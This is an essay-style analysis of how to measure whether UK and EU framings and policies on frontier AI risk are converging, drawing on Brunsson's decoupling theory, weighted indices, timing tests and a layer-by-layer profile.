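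Neither the presence nor the absence of a law reliably shows how a government sees AI risk. Negotiators can pass a duty that few of them wanted in that form, as happened with parts of the AI Act. A government can also fear a danger and still refuse to legislate. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Business Secretary thought proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. If that was his real reason for opposing a duty to test models, we can infer very little from its absence about how dangerous he thinks they are.

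Howlett and Rayner (2006), in *Convergence and Divergence in ‘New Governance’ Arrangements*, similarly found that aims and ideas in European forest and fisheries policy had converged to a limited extent, but the tools for carrying them out differed significantly. They attributed the differences mainly to how each policy developed, including the changing capacities of domestic government and private groups. They also found that pressure to converge is weak without the force of international law or a competitive advantage.

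Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence within convergence" and cite Howlett and Rayner as showing that countries can share broad goals but differ completely on policy instruments. But Howlett and Rayner found only limited convergence, even on goals. Their finding shows that governments can converge on goals without converging on instruments, but not that they usually share goals.

Their explanation fits frontier AI fairly well. No treaty obliges Britain to copy the AI Act, and Reynolds sees competition for access to models as a reason not to. British and EU laws would therefore probably differ even if London and Brussels agreed entirely about the danger, so a difference in law is weak evidence of a difference in framing. Similar laws that nobody was obliged to adopt are somewhat better evidence of a similar framing, though the reasons for adopting them still need checking.

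Enforcement depends on what officials fear, but also on whether an incident occurs, whether they happen to find out about it, and whether they have the legal power and staff time to pursue it. 高 reports that Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. If OpenAI had published nothing, the AI Office might have had no such case to pursue that summer, even with the same view of loss of control.

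Researchers can partly solve this by recording whether anything prompted each action. AISI's creation of a criminal misuse team and the Commission's choice of agenda for the Scientific Panel's special meeting were fairly free choices. A letter to a company that has just admitted a breach is a weaker sign of priorities, because officials would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

### When talk and action compensate for each other

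These arguments rest on the assumption that talk, law and practice are imperfect signs of the same underlying concern. But the Swedish organisation scholar Nils Brunsson argued in *Organizing for Inconsistencies* (1986) that organisations facing incompatible demands can talk to satisfy one group, decide to satisfy another and act to satisfy a third. Pollitt's first three stages match the three in Brunsson's later book, *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989).

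His best example is a Swedish city that had money for only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians listed 44 projects with a school at the top and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they put the school next to last on a new list. A month later they approved a budget that included two projects from the top of the new list and two from the bottom. Over the next year, the city carried out only one of these, a new town hall.

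Someone who studied the campaign would have concluded that the city's priority was education. The politicians' talk was systematically misleading, because promising the school satisfied voters for whom the council was not going to build it. Brunsson writes that action in one direction becomes easier with "a compensating ideology in another direction". He suggests this may be why a liberal government carried out Sweden's most extensive nationalisation of industry.

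*Decoupling* is a lasting gap between what an organisation says or enacts and what it does. In Brunsson's account, this gap can help an organisation survive, and nobody has to be dishonest, because the talk and the action can come from different departments. A later essay, *Forms of Talk-Action-Inconsistency*, adds *reverse coupling*, in which an organisation's actions counteract its ambitious talk and so compensate for it.

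British policy in late 2026 looks a little like this. On 30 November, Prime Minister Burnham called for humanity to "draw a line in the sand", and six days later Business Secretary Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models before release. On Brunsson's account, Burnham's strong words would have made it easier for Reynolds to refuse. Brunsson also thought that organisations under conflicting pressures are attracted to problems nobody can solve, because nobody can then insist on a solution. On an uncharitable reading, Reynolds's point that no single country could pass such a law is an example of this.

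On a more charitable reading, Reynolds did not contradict Burnham, who had asked for an international agreement but had not promised a domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) describes the government's position as international agreement first and dedicated legislation afterwards. The claim that Britain cannot act alone also has some basis. Even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wants a law, notes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

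The two explanations predict different outcomes. If Britain secures its Manchester Compact in 2027 and then introduces a bill, the government was following a sequence. If it instead uses the compact as a reason not to legislate, Brunsson's account looks much stronger.

Time also helps to distinguish decoupling from ordinary delay. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, but the Act set the date when enforcement would begin. Britain is a better candidate for decoupling, because it promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models without setting a date, and more than two years later there was still no bill.

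If compensation is common, rhetoric is worse than a noisy indicator, because strong talk about a danger could signal that little action will follow. Someone comparing policies based on speeches would then be wrong more often than by chance.

### Whether framings converge and whether policies converge

Much of the apparent conflict between the indicators comes from asking two questions at once: whether two governments increasingly describe the dangers of AI in the same way, and whether they increasingly do the same things about them.

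In the same week, two British officials expressed equal fears but proposed opposite remedies. Constantin reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds wanted no legal duty to test. If two governments differed like this, they could describe the problem, the cause and the moral stakes identically while only one had a licensing law.

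If a remedy is part of a frame, governments with opposite remedies do not share a framing. But a government may recommend remedies it has not adopted, and comparing the two separately shows whether either has converged. Prime Minister Burnham asked the world to agree that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should check how they manage risks. Both recommendations were close to existing EU rules, but his government had not put similar rules into British law. The recommended remedies had therefore partly converged, though the adopted ones had not.

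Governments can also adopt the same rule for different reasons. Suppose two countries both require labels on AI-generated content, one to protect elections and the other to protect musicians. If someone proposes an exemption for songs, the first government has no reason to object, but the second would think it defeats the law's purpose. Differences in framing often show up when a rule needs amending, so amendments and exemptions are good places to look for them.

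Drawing on the sociologists Walter Powell and Paul DiMaggio, Pollitt lists several ways organisations can adopt the same form without sharing a view of the problem. They may be under orders, copy a leader because they are unsure what to do, or follow the norms of a profession. A country could set up an AI testing institute for any of these reasons. Its founding would be evidence of policy convergence, but researchers would have to read its mandate to learn which dangers the government had in mind.

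Britain and the EU have similar rules on intimate images made with AI. 高 reports that the EU law postponing the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that generate explicit sexual content without the consent of the person shown, from 2 December 2026. Britain has banned the use of AI to create such images, a ban Narayan presented as protecting women and girls from a new social harm. The EU's ban applies to systems, while Narayan described a ban on a use. The two bans still show some policy convergence on rights in 2026, which a study limited to frontier models would miss. Whether the reasons also match depends on what EU legislators said when they added the ban.

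Rhetoric from matched documents is the best main indicator of whether framings are converging, because a framing is a way of presenting risks and governments present them in speeches. The triggers of legal duties and unprompted actions by officials are useful checks on the rhetoric. Law and practice should come first when the question is whether policies are converging, and speeches can do little more than suggest where to look.

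Claims about convergence can themselves be rhetoric. In 1993, a British Treasury minister defended privatisation partly by saying that almost every developed country was doing it. *Convergence: The Useful Myth?* suggests that such claims may be useful to the people who make them whether or not practice converges. A minister's statement that Britain and the EU are growing closer on AI is therefore another piece of rhetoric to code, and shouldn't settle whether they are converging.

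### Combining the indicators in an index

A weighted index multiplies the gap in each layer by a weight and adds the results:

I = Σ wₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is the gap between Britain and the EU in layer k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The gaps in this invented example run from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common).

| | 2023 | 2026 | Weight in index A | Weight in index B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in rhetoric | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
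| Gap in law | 40 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gap in practice | 50 | 55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Index A | 52.5 | 43.75 | | |
| Index B | 48 | 52 | | |

Index A shows convergence and index B shows divergence, but both sets of weights are defensible. Index A gives rhetoric half the total weight because rhetoric is closest to framing, while index B gives law and practice more weight because they demand more of governments. If law and practice are weighted equally, the result changes from divergence to convergence once the weight of rhetoric passes about 0.29. No theory is precise enough to justify choosing 0.25 over 0.35, or the reverse.

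Equal weights don't solve the problem. If rhetoric, law and practice each get a third of the weight, the index falls slightly, from 50 to 48.3. But if another researcher measures rhetoric on a broader scale that halves every gap, 60 and 30 become 30 and 15, and the equally weighted index rises from 40 to 43.3. The choice of scale works like a second set of weights, and few readers will notice it.

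When the gaps in all the layers move in the same direction, the index shows that direction whatever positive weights it uses. It is reliable on direction only when the layers agree, and in that case listing the layers gives the same answer. The index can also hide change. If a government talks more about a danger because it is doing less about it, the two changes can cancel out and leave the index flat.

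An index is more useful for comparing fifty countries, because few readers would study fifty profiles. Publishing its results for a range of weights would show which countries' verdicts change. With only two governments to compare, there is little need to compress the evidence into an index.

### Testing whether talk comes first

A timing test uses the order of events instead of adding the layers together. The simplest version asks whether emphasis on a danger in one year predicts a change in the law the next year:

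L(t) − L(t − 1) = a + λ · T(t − 1) + error

L is the strength of a government's legal duties on the danger, T is the emphasis on it in speeches, and a is a constant. A positive λ means stronger law tends to follow stronger talk. On Brunsson's account, λ should be negative. A value near zero would mean talk does not help predict law.

Britain and the EU have too few years of data to estimate λ, but researchers can still check whether a law followed an individual statement. They need to set a deadline beforehand, such as 18 months, because a law on almost any subject will eventually follow.

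| Statement | What happened in law |
|---|---|
| Sunak, October 2023: no rush to regulate | No law on frontier AI before he left office in July 2024 |
| King's Speech, July 2024: the government will seek legislation on the most powerful models | No bill within 18 months, or by December 2026 |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023: AI should respect people's rights | The AI Act entered into force 11 months later, but the Commission had drafted it in 2021 |
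| Von der Leyen, September 2026: agents escape and models improve themselves | Duties on the most capable models had been in the Act since 2024 |
| Narayan, October 2026: ministers may use the cyber bill against loss of control | The government tabled a clause on AI a week later |

Of the five statements, only Narayan's came before a matching change in the law. It came just a week before, so officials had probably started drafting already, and it looks more like the announcement of a decision than a sign of one to come. On loss of control, the EU legislated first and its president gave the subject prominence two years later. The common belief that rhetoric changes before the law does is therefore unreliable, at least for the EU. However, the five statements were chosen for their prominence and are not a proper sample. A real test would include every statement that met a selection rule written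 in advance.

### The profile for Britain and the EU

A profile gives a separate verdict for each layer and does not combine them. Confidence in a verdict is high if the verdict holds under other reasonable choices of documents and scores, medium if it depends on thin but consistent evidence, and low if changing one debatable choice could overturn it.

| Layer | Autumn 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 | Change since 2023 | Confidence |
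|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhetoric | Apart on loss of control, misuse and rights | Close, with growth and dependence to the fore | Close on the three dangers, apart on growth | Closer on dangers | Low |
| Mandates | Only Britain has a body for frontier AI | Both have one; AISI does less on bias | Both cover weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control; only the EU names rights | Closer on security, slightly apart on rights | Medium on security, low on rights |
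| Law on frontier models | No duties in force on either side | EU duties apply but are not enforceable | EU duties are enforceable; Britain has a draft clause | Further apart | High |
| Practice on frontier models | Britain is starting to test models | AISI tests by agreement; the AI Office relies on informal contact | Both test by agreement; only the EU sends formal requests | Closer on testing, further apart on enforcement | Medium |

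Budgets have no row because there are no EU figures to compare with the British ones.

Judged by law, the gap between Britain and the European Union has grown, whether or not two governments without a rule count as alike. It has grown since 2023 if they do, and since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024 if they do not.

The verdict on rhetoric gets a low grade because choosing a different start date or EU speaker changes it. Coding a larger set of matched documents, with two coders and a reliability test, would improve the profile more than any other single change. It could raise the grade or reverse the verdict.

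### What would count against convergence

Nobody wrote down in 2023 what would refute a claim of convergence, so the profile describes what happened and does not test a prediction. Researchers can still do so before the next measurement. The end of 2027 would be a good date for it, since Britain's G20 presidency will be ending and more than a year will have passed since the summer of 2026.

The claim most worth testing is that British and EU framings of loss of control are converging. It should count as refuted if, in matched documents, the gap between the shares of emphasis they give this risk is no narrower in late 2027 than in autumn 2023. A narrowing smaller than the usual difference between two statements by the same government should count as no change. The claim would also be seriously weakened if either AISI or the AI Office dropped loss of control from its work while the other kept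 it, even if British and EU political leaders still described the risk in similar terms.

Policy convergence needs a separate test. On the MPs' ten-item checklist, the gap was 14 points in August 2024. If it is still 14 or more at the end of 2027, British and EU law will not have converged since 2024, whatever ministers say about working together. The British clause alone would not narrow the gap enough.

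Researchers should also agree now on what not to count as evidence that framings have converged: joint declarations such as the Manchester Compact, statements made just after an accident, and phrases borrowed from the head of an AI company.
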